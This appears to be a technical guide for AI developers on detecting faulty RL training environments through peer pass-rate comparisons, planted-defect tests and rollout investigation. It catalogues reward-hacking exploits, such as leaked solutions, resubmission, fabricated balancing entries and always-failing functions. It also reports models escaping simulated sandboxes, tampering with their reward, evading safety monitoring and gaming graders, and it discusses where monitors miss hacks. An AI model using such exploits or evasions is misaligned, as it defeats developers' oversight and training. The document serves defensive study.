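| The reward favours the wrong behaviour, such as extra tool calls | 11 | High in score, not in real success | Fast |
| Failures end the rollout early | 49 | Low if recorded as zero | Slow or erratic |
| The grading model fails or times out | 11 | Usually low | Little change |
| Wrong grading and impossible tasks | 34 | Low | Slow |
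| Empty prompts, or task lists that change or run in order of difficulty | 3 | Low for empty prompts | Misleading in the training log |
| An ungraded message ends the episode | 24 | Low | Fast, as the policy learns to avoid it |
| The grader accepts repeated submissions | 48 | High if the policy resubmits | Fast, once discovered |
| Agents working together interfere with one another | 24 | Slightly low | Little change |
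| Honest work is blocked, or results are hidden | 23 | Low | Slow |

Most of these defects could affect the pass rate, but a high or low rate would rarely be enough to identify the type of defect. Learning speed is most useful for detecting exploits that the policy discovers during the run. It adds little for defects that are active from the start, such as impossible tasks, unless they are so common that the policy can't improve.

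Leaks were the most common defect, affecting 41% of the mix, and they are among the hardest to find by comparison. Suppose a peer group has the same share of leaking environments, and the leaks raise their pass rates above those of all the sound ones. The median would then be at the 85th percentile of the sound environments, by the formula given earlier for shared faults. A leaking environment's pass rate would look only slightly high, and a difficult sound environment's could look suspiciously low.

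The comparison is better suited to defects that occur in a few environments and affect many tasks in each. The 14 environments with recoverable solutions and the 16 with constant-answer scores are good test cases, provided they don't all belong to the same family.

### Planting defects in sound environments

The audit cannot tell a developer how often a peer comparison finds defects. To measure that, the developer can plant defects on purpose:

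1. Choose environments that have passed a careful audit. They should come from several task families and from both large and small peer groups.
2. Copy each one and add a single type of defect from the table. Make several versions in which the defect affects different shares of the tasks.
3. Measure the pass rate and learning speed of each copy, and use these results in place of the original's. If the original stays in the comparison, the copy has an unusually close peer that a real environment would lack.
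4. Run the comparison with the usual peer groups and cut-offs, and count how many copies it flags. Count the flags on unchanged environments as well.

The person who sets the cut-offs should not know which environments contain a defect. Gou and Lu took a related precaution in their experiments on faulty training data by writing down the protocol before the main runs. They also varied the amount of corruption, from a single value to every value.

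Sound environments are hard to choose because a recently repaired one may still be faulty. When Zarov and colleagues closed one route to a solution, the policy often found another. The 24 rollouts in which the policy obtained the solution from outside came after a fix that had removed the solution from the environment's own files. An auditor should therefore check a repaired environment's new rollouts before using it in the test.

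### Recalculating old results

The developer can run a simple version of the test without new rollouts. If a defect makes a task impossible, the developer can change that task's recorded passes to failures and recalculate the pass rate. If a defect makes the grader accept anything, the recorded failures become passes instead.

We plant a defect in one of the nine sound bug-fixing environments from the robust z-score example, the one with a pass rate of 30%. The table shows the environment's new pass rate and its robust z-score on the logit scale, assuming the affected tasks are of typical difficulty.

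| Share of tasks affected | Pass rate if they become impossible | Score | Pass rate if they always pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 0.0 | 37% | 0.7 |
| 50% | 15% | −1.7 | 65% | 3.2 |
| 75% | 7.5% | −3.6 | 82.5% | 5.3 |
| 90% | 3% | −5.8 | 93% | 7.6 |

With the usual cut-off of 3.5, the comparison would flag an environment only if about three quarters of its tasks were impossible, so it would miss one in which half were. The developer can discover this weakness in an afternoon, before relying on the method. More rollouts would hardly improve detection, but a lower cut-off or more similar peers would.

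The developer should first plant one defect at a time, then several in the same peer group. The difference in detection between the two tests shows how much masking weakens the method. Weston and colleagues made a similar comparison on card accounts, testing peer groups with and without contamination by fraud.

### Exploits that the policy has to find

Recalculation doesn't work for an exploit that the policy may or may not discover, so the developer has to run the policy in the modified environment and record whether it uses the exploit. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) describe a way to automate this. They wrap an existing environment in software that adds a known weakness, such as a file containing the answer, and logs every use of it. They leave the original reward function unchanged.

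Twelve models were tested on text games. A model counted as exploiting a weakness if it did so at least once in three consecutive games. On average, models read a hidden answer in 13% of trials and exploited a bug in the game's code in 35%. The models differed widely, with GPT-5.4 never reading the hidden answer and Grok 4.1 Fast reading it in 56% of trials.

If the policy doesn't use a planted exploit, the pass rate stays the same, so the comparison can't be expected to flag that environment. The developer should therefore report two detection rates, one for the exploits the policy uses and one for all the planted exploits. If the policy uses 8 of 20 planted exploits and the comparison flags 6 of those 8 environments, the rates are 75% and 30%. The policy could start using the other 12 exploits later, when it is more capable.

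In most of the games and models that Roth and colleagues tested, models also exploited weaknesses more often when the game was harder. This complicates comparing pass rates, because an exploit can raise a hard environment's very low pass rate to an ordinary one. The test should therefore include exploits planted in hard environments, where the comparison works only if the environment is grouped with the right peers.

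The results apply only to the policy used in the test. Rajan makes the same point about audits, and recommends naming the attacking model and repeating the runs. In three runs, the same attacker found exploits in 28, 29 and 28 of 49 coding tasks, but in 35 different tasks across all three. A developer who runs the policy only once could miss some exploits it can find.

### Testing learning speed

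Measuring learning speed requires training. The developer can continue training from a saved checkpoint in two branches, one with the original environments and one with a few modified copies. Both branches should use the same settings and number of steps. A third branch, with no defects but a different random seed, shows how much the speeds vary by chance.

The third branch is important because faults may not show up in average rewards when training is noisy. On Gou and Lu's tasks, changing the random seed changed the final result about as much as, or more than, corrupting one value did.

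Only a few copies in each branch should contain exploits, to limit the risk that the policy learns an exploit there and uses it in the peers. The developer should also discard the trained policy afterwards. Zarov and colleagues cite evidence that models trained to exploit coding environments can go on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage.

Full training runs for every defect would be far too expensive, so it makes sense to test them all by recalculation or with a frozen policy, and to use training branches only for exploits that the policy finds gradually.

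### How Anthropic tested its training monitor

Anthropic describes a similar test in its April 2026 risk report for Claude Mythos Preview. An automated monitor checks rollouts for bad behaviour during reinforcement learning. Anthropic ran it on a varied set of realistic reward hacks and on datasets already known to make models misbehave more broadly. The monitor reliably detected all of the datasets and about 90% of the reward hacks.

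A hack counted as detected only if the monitor caught it often enough for Anthropic to have rated it a severe issue during training. A peer comparison needs a similar standard. If a planted defect raises an environment from 90th to 30th in the ranking but investigators look only at the top ten, the comparison has missed the defect.

Anthropic also lists the kinds of hack that the monitor missed. In some, the model did only the part of the task that the grader would check, or found tasks that gave free points. Comparing pass rates might help here, because it doesn't depend on recognising the behaviour as cheating. If an environment gives enough free points, its scores will be high whether or not the rollouts look suspicious. This is a good reason to test the monitor and the comparison on the same defects and see which ones both miss.

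The 90% figure can't be used to predict how well a peer comparison would do, because the monitor reads the text of rollouts and the comparison uses only summary numbers. The figure also covers only known hacks, and a monitor may do worse on ones that nobody has thought of. Anthropic also checks for faulty environments before training, but it hasn't measured how well that check works. The check found many problems, but Anthropic knows that it did not catch all of them in time.

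A comparison may find no trace of deliberate poisoning. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) implanted a backdoor by poisoning about 2% of the training data and saw no significant change in overall reward.

### Flags raised and defects missed

A detection rate means little without the number of flags, because a method can catch every defect by flagging every environment. Weston and colleagues showed both with a performance curve, which plots the share of all accounts flagged (vertical axis) against the share of frauds missed (horizontal axis) at different thresholds. A lower curve is better, and flagging accounts at random gives a straight line from the top left to the bottom right.

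The vertical axis counts correct flags as well as false ones, since investigators have to examine both. Weston and colleagues also summarised the curve as twice the area under it, which is about 1 for random flags and smaller for better methods.

In an invented test, 15 of 147 environments contain planted defects, and the developer ranks all 147 with two methods.

| Environments inspected | Missed by method A | Missed by method B | Missed by random choice |
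|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (7%) | 7 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| 20 (14%) | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| 40 (27%) | 5 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

If we join these points with straight lines, twice the area is 0.50 for method A and 0.36 for method B, so method B looks better overall. But the area includes thresholds that a team will never use if it can inspect only ten environments. That team should choose method A, which would find eight defects instead of five.

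The measure should therefore match the number of investigations the team can carry out. Weston and colleagues describe the card issuer's aim as minimising fraud given that number. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Summary* describes a measure based on the same idea, the precision among the top k cards, where k is the number investigators can check in a day. With k set to ten, the precision is 80% for method A and 50% for method B. According to the handbook, the AUC, which covers every threshold, is poorly suited to problems like fraud detection where one class is much rarer than the other.

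If the team could hire more investigators, a better measure would be the total loss from time spent on false flags and damage from missed defects. The damage is hard to measure, but even a rough estimate is useful. If a missed defect would waste 20 days of work and an investigation takes one day, it is worth investigating any environment with more than a 5% chance of being defective.

A method should also do better than random flagging within the same families and difficulty levels. Otherwise, its success may only reflect that some families contain more planted defects. Rajan used this kind of check, comparing the pass rates of hackable tasks with those of 2,000 randomly drawn sets matched on difficulty. Many of the apparent differences were no larger than those of the random sets.

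### How many flags are right?

Planted defects are much more common in the test than real ones may be in a training run. The test measures the detection rate and the false-flag rate, but the share of flags that are right also depends on how many environments are defective:

share of flags that are right = d × S / (d × S + (1 − d) × F)

Here d is the share of environments that are defective, S is the share of defective environments flagged, and F is the share of sound ones flagged. Suppose S is 60% and F is 5%. For 147 environments, the expected numbers are:

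| Share defective | Defective environments | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7 | 8.8 | 6.6 | 57% |
| 1% | 1.5 | 0.9 | 7.3 | 11% |

Bolton and Hand describe the same effect for rare frauds. At a defect rate of 10%, the team investigates fewer than two environments for each defect it finds. At 1%, it investigates about nine, which is still far fewer than the about 100 it would need if it picked environments at random.

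Both rates are realistic for particular types of defect. In the Avalon-M1 audit, 14 environments (9.5%) had recoverable solutions, and two (1.4%) had submissions that stored known answers. If any fix counts as a defect and each repository holds one environment, 78% of the mix was defective. The formula would then predict that 98% of flags are correct, but this is misleading because almost any list of environments would consist mostly of defective ones. The detection rate would also probably be well below 60%, since most of the peers would be faulty too.

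A small test leaves the rates S and F uncertain. If the comparison flags 12 of 20 planted defects, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. If it flags 2 of 40 sound environments, the false-flag rate could be from 1.4% to 16.5%. If 10% of environments are defective and the detection rate is 60%, the uncertainty in the false-flag rate alone means that between 29% and 83% of flags would be correct.

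The developer can narrow it by including every audited environment as an unchanged control, which doesn't require planting more defects. Someone should investigate the flags on these controls before counting them as false, in case the audit missed a real defect.

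## Investigating a flagged environment

Once a comparison has flagged an environment, someone has to find out why it is unusual. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, because the cause may be something simple, such as a crashed server or a poor choice of peers. The effort estimates in this table are rough guesses for an environment with a few hundred tasks.

| Step | Effort | What it can rule out |
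|---|---|---|
| Check the recorded data | An hour | Logging faults, crashes counted as failures, a changed grader |
| Repeat the comparison with other peers | An hour | A flag caused by the choice of peers |
| Run trivial policies | A few hours | Rewards for doing nothing |
| Read the best rollouts and any cluster at one score | A day | Common exploits |
| Regrade a sample with an independent grader | A few days | Widespread grading errors |
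| Have a person attempt tasks that nobody passes | Several days | Impossible tasks, among those tried |

If the policy is attacking its sandbox or reaching systems outside it, the developer should suspend the environment first and investigate afterwards.

### Checking the data and the peers

Suppose an environment gives the policy a spreadsheet of a company's accounts and asks it to correct any mistakes. At step 150 of training, a frozen checkpoint attempts 160 tasks four times each and passes 352 of the 640 rollouts, or 55%. Ten other office environments have a median pass rate of 22% and a spread of 0.40 on the logit scale, so this one has a robust z-score of 3.7.

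The developer first checks that the number is real and finds that the grader version and turn limit haven't changed, the totals counted at the environment match the log, and only six rollouts crashed. Checking the data also matters later in an investigation. Zarov and colleagues, for example, confirmed every audit finding on the raw event logs before acting on it.

Comparing the environment with different peers explains part of the gap. Environments with similar task content have a median of 26%, which lowers the score to 3.1. A regression on expert time predicts 30%, because experts can correct these accounts fairly quickly, and this lowers the score to 2.6. That is below the usual cut-off but still high enough to justify a few hours' work.

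### Policies that should score nothing

The next step is to run several trivial policies. One submits an empty file, one always gives the same answer, one always fails, and one returns its input unchanged. All of them should score about zero.

Zarov and colleagues found exploits that earned high scores in some environments. In one, the task was to write a graphics driver. For one function, 93% of the visible tests passed only if the function failed, so a driver in which it always failed could score very well. The three best scores were between 0.71 and 0.76, and about 80% of each came from this trick. The best honest driver scored 0.37. In a chemistry environment, the task was to propose ingredients for making a given molecule. Submitting the molecule itself as the ingredient scored 0.67, more than the average for honest wrong answers.

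Guessing at random is another useful test. Suppose a grader multiplies the share of valid cases that a program accepts by the share of invalid cases that it rejects. A program that accepts everything gets 1 × 0 = 0, but a coin flip gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Zarov and colleagues fixed this kind of problem with Youden's J:

J = (share of valid cases accepted) + (share of invalid cases rejected) − 1

Both programs now score zero. The trivial policies have also become permanent tests, so a later change to a grader can't bring the problem back unnoticed.

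In the accounts environment, a policy that returns every spreadsheet unchanged passes 48 of the 160 tasks, or 30%. The accounts in those tasks contain no mistakes. The supplier sensibly included them so that the policy being trained wouldn't learn to invent mistakes. The policy that changes nothing scores zero on the peer environments.

The real policy passed 180 of its 192 rollouts on these 48 tasks. On the other 112 tasks it passed 172 of 448, or 38%, which lowers the score against the original peers to 2.0. However, the accounts without mistakes may not explain the whole flag.

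### Reading and regrading rollouts

When rewards are graded, it is best to start with the highest-scoring rollouts and any large group with identical scores, as Zarov and colleagues did. Pass-or-fail rewards don't rank the passing rollouts, so it is better to read a random sample of them. The record of file edits shows what a rollout actually submitted.

Some faults are visible only by comparing consecutive rollouts. Auriel W describes environments that don't fully reset, so the policy earns or loses reward for something left over from the previous attempt. Another fault is a call that times out and silently returns a default value, which can look like a success.

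The developer reads 30 of the 172 passes in the accounts environment. In 12 of them, the policy never found the mistake. Instead, it added a made-up entry that made the totals balance, which is all the grader checks. Because the sample is small, the true share of such passes among all 172 could be anywhere from about 25% to 60%.

A second, independent grader gives a better estimate of the true pass rate. It should share no code with the original and preferably test something different. Here it checks whether the policy corrected the cell containing the mistake. The developer resubmits the 172 passes and 100 failures, and the second grader rejects 70 of the passes and accepts none of the failures. The true pass rate is therefore about 102 in 448, or 23%, almost exactly the peers' median. The second grader can also be wrong, so a person should review some of the cases where the two graders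 disagree.

Regrading on altered inputs detects an exploit only if the alterations break it. In the compiler environment, where one rollout stored known answers, the grader already used altered copies of the tests, but only names and spacing had changed. The stored answers matched all 518 altered programs. When Zarov and colleagues changed the code more deeply, for example by adding redundant brackets, the stored answers failed on 98.6% of the rewritten programs.

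### Tasks that nobody passes

Sixty of the 112 tasks have no honest pass in four attempts, but four attempts are too few to show that a task is impossible. A model with a true pass rate of 10% on a task will fail it four times in a row 66% of the time. The developer runs 60 more attempts at each of the 60 tasks, and 18 still have no pass. The true pass rates on those 18 are probably below 5%.

An accountant then attempts those 18 tasks with the same files, tools and instructions as the policy. At 45 minutes each, this takes almost two working days. The accountant solves 13 and finds that the other five need a bank statement missing from the files. The developer submits the 13 solutions to both graders, because a grader that rejects correct work would also explain why no attempt had passed. Failing the five tasks without finding this gap would be weaker evidence that they are impossible, since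 a possible task can still be too hard for one expert.

Impossible tasks waste compute, and Anthropic found that environments that are vulnerable to cheating, or impossible to solve without it, also contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

### Deciding what to do

| Choice | Cost if the environment is sound | Cost if it is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | None | The policy goes on learning from the fault |
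| Watch | Time spent reading rollouts | The same, until someone confirms the fault |
| Reduce its share of training | Slower learning of a useful skill | Slower harm, but the exploit still earns reward |
| Suspend | No training on it during the review | Little further harm, but also no training on its good tasks |
| Repair | Wasted work, and a stricter grader may block honest solutions | The repair may leave another exploit open |
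| Return to an earlier checkpoint | All training since then | The same, but the policy loses what the fault taught it |

A developer can reasonably suspend an environment without being certain that it is faulty. If L is the loss from suspending a sound environment and H is the loss from leaving a faulty one in place, suspension is worthwhile when the probability of a fault is above L / (L + H). If L is 2 days of work and H is 20, the threshold is 9%.

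Reducing an environment's share of training may require a fixed limit, because a sampler like Avalon-M1's samples an environment more often when its reward changes quickly and could undo the reduction.

Another option is to keep the environment and penalise any cheating that a monitor detects. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that this can teach the policy to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Their alternative confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. It also prevented some cheating that the monitors couldn't detect, but the researchers tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

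The best choice for the accounts environment is to suspend and repair it. The developer adopts the independent grader, drops the five impossible tasks until the supplier provides the bank statements, and pairs each correct set of accounts with one that contains a mistake. Returning everything unchanged now fails. The frozen checkpoint passes 22% of the repaired tasks, and a fresh sample of its passes shows no new exploit.

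The developer still has to decide whether to return the policy to an earlier checkpoint. They search the rollouts of other environments for made-up balancing entries and find none, so the behavior doesn't seem to have spread. Training can continue from the current checkpoint, and the new grader will discourage the behavior in the environment where it began.

### When the outlier is the best environment

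An unusual environment may be the most valuable in its family. Suppose the policy passes 95% of tasks in every spreadsheet environment except one, where it passes 20%. About 97% of 16-attempt groups from the unusual environment will contain both passes and failures, compared with 56% from the others. The policy can learn more there, provided the tasks are sound.

Fast learning can also be a good sign. A developer who automatically removed every environment where the model learns quickly would lose the ones that a sampler like Avalon-M1's tends to pick. The developer should therefore check whether the unusual result is genuine, and keep any environment that passes every step, however high its score.

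### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Anthropic's account of 31 August 2026 describes how the company handled faulty environments. It had been building tools to monitor what its models learn since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to reward hack went undetected until late in training. The tools grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of all environments before and during training.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It had picked up the habit in environments whose prompts did mention one. It also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint that predated these habits and changed the environments to keep the model from relearning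 them. The case for returning to an earlier checkpoint is stronger here than in the accounts example because the behaviour had spread beyond the tasks where the model learned it.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. A person had to make a decision about each flagged environment. Anthropic had also traced some accidental training on the model's chain of thought to several misconfigurations.

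In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and overhauled the software behind them. Rewards and environments now have to follow an agreed specification. During the freeze, environment owners tested and repaired their environments while Anthropic rebuilt its review process. It flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It reinstated them only after repair, and every repaired environment had to be certified again before entering another run.

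These flags came from automated and human review. The account doesn't describe comparing environments with their peers, so a developer can't use the 10% figure to estimate how many faults a peer comparison would find.

Some flawed environments went undetected. Monitors correctly flagged others, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so those environments stayed in training too long. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. In the accounts example, a reviewer who stopped after the trivial policies could have made the same mistake, because the 48 tasks without errors explained part of the gap but not all of it. A sensible rule is that whoever dismisses a flag must write down the innocent cause and show that it accounts for the whole gap.

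Anthropic also tested what happens without these protections. It trained an Opus-class model (Opus is one of its lines of large models) on 80 real environments. Monitoring had caught models cheating in some of them during real training runs, and quality reviewers had found the others hackable. Anthropic then tested the model in simulated incidents, where another language model produced the result of every action.

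The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, including those of third parties. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

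The comparison with the earlier version of the model is good evidence that training on hackable environments caused the change. It doesn't show how much harm one missed environment would do, because all 80 environments were hackable. Anthropic says cheating in training isn't the only cause of misalignment. Its accompanying Alignment Science post reports evidence that environments designed for alignment training can substantially reduce reward hacking.

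Anthropic separately paused higher-risk environments after the July incidents. It told Axios that it wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). By the end of August most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or a better classifier.

### Telling a supplier without accusing it

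A developer often needs the supplier's help to explain a flag. Medicare's comparative billing reports, which CMS (the agency that runs Medicare) presents as educational, show how to ask for it. In a sample report published by the American Academy of Ophthalmology, "Significantly Higher" means at or above the 90th percentile. About one doctor in ten will reach that level on any given measure even if every doctor bills correctly, so the result can't reasonably count as an accusation.

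Palmetto GBA tells recipients that its reports are neither punitive nor a sign of fraud. It asks them to check that their claims are accurate, consider why they might be outliers, and confirm that they used the right billing codes. A representative may call to discuss the answers. Kent Moore of the American Academy of Family Physicians told members in 2021 that a report is visible only to the doctor it covers, requires no response, and is not a precursor to an audit.

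Doctors have some reason to doubt the last point, since a report can draw attention to them even if it is not an accusation. ACAAI says much the same as Moore but adds that Medicare may refer selected doctors for further review and education. In Cardiovascular Business' *Watch List?*, the health lawyer Amy Fehn says she has worked with providers who faced an audit after receiving a report. CMS's *Transmittal 12772* (2024) lists the reports among the secondary sources that contractors should consider when deciding what to analyse further, while claims data remain the primary source.

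Medicare has also sent much blunter letters. *Physician Antipsychotic Overprescribing Letters and Cognitive, Behavioral, and Physical Health Outcomes* describes a trial that randomly divided the doctors who prescribed the most quetiapine, an antipsychotic, into two groups. One group received three letters in 2015 saying that their prescribing was high compared with their peers' and was under review. The other received letters about an unrelated regulation.

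The milder approach is the better starting point with an environment supplier. The developer can send the pass rate, the peers' median, a description of the peers and a few puzzling rollouts, and ask what might explain the difference. It should also say that the environment could be suspended. The supplier of the accounts environment could have explained the 48 mistake-free tasks in one email. CMS's *Request for Information* (2024) asked doctors whether the peer groups in the billing reports captured meaningful differences, and suppliers may likewise know that a peer group is wrong.

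### Why a flag cannot show intent

A flag shows only that an environment's numbers are unusual. Even a confirmed defect seldom shows whether somebody planted it. Zarov and colleagues found that in 519 of the 2,698 tasks in one public coding environment, the policy could read the finished solution on another branch of the code repository. Someone could have left the solutions there as sabotage or simply forgotten to delete the branches.

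Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as who introduced the defect and when, whether the supplier tried to hide it, and whether it reappeared in a different form after a repair. A defect that occurs only in response to a rare trigger is more suspicious than one that affects every task. The developer should save the original environment and its change history before repairing anything, because a repair can destroy this evidence. If tampering is a serious possibility, the developer should do this before contacting the supplier.

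Medicare handles billing errors and suspected fraud separately. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, tells its contractors to correct ordinary errors and to take more severe action when errors are repeated or suggest fraud. Evidence of fraud goes to specialised contractors, who investigate it and refer potential cases to the government's Office of Inspector General. Similarly, a developer's quality team can handle broken graders and pass suspected sabotage to the security team.

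### Updating the peers and the cut-offs

After confirming a defect, the developer should update the baseline for other environments by removing the faulty environment's old pass rate from its peer groups and adding the new one once the repair has passed review.

Recomputing the scores after removing confirmed defects can reveal others that the first comparison missed. In the earlier example with five leaking graders among eleven environments, the pass rates were 19, 24, 25, 27, 30, 31, 60, 63, 66, 68 and 71%, and the highest robust z-score was only 2.2. Suppose investigators work down from the top, confirm the leaks at 71% and 68%, and remove both values. The median of the remaining nine is 30% and the MAD is 6, so the environments at 66% and 63% score 4.0 and 3.7, both above the usual cut-off. The one at 60% scores 3.4, just below it.

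An environment that turns out to be sound should stay in the peer group, even if it was an outlier. Removing it would make the group look more uniform than it is and cause more false flags. If the investigation showed that the environment was mislabeled, the developer should move it to the right group.

The developer should record every flag's score, the steps taken and the outcome, and use these results to improve the cut-off. If investigators confirm faults as often among scores of 2.5 to 3.5 as among higher ones, the cut-off is too high. If they confirm almost none in that range, lowering the cut-off would waste their time. They also need to inspect a few random unflagged environments to estimate how many defects the comparison misses.

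Wrong dismissals distort these records. If 60% of flags are correct but reviewers dismiss a quarter of the correct ones, the records will show only 45% as correct. The developer might then raise the cut-off and miss even more defects. A second person could help catch wrong dismissals by reviewing a sample of dismissed flags without seeing the first decision.
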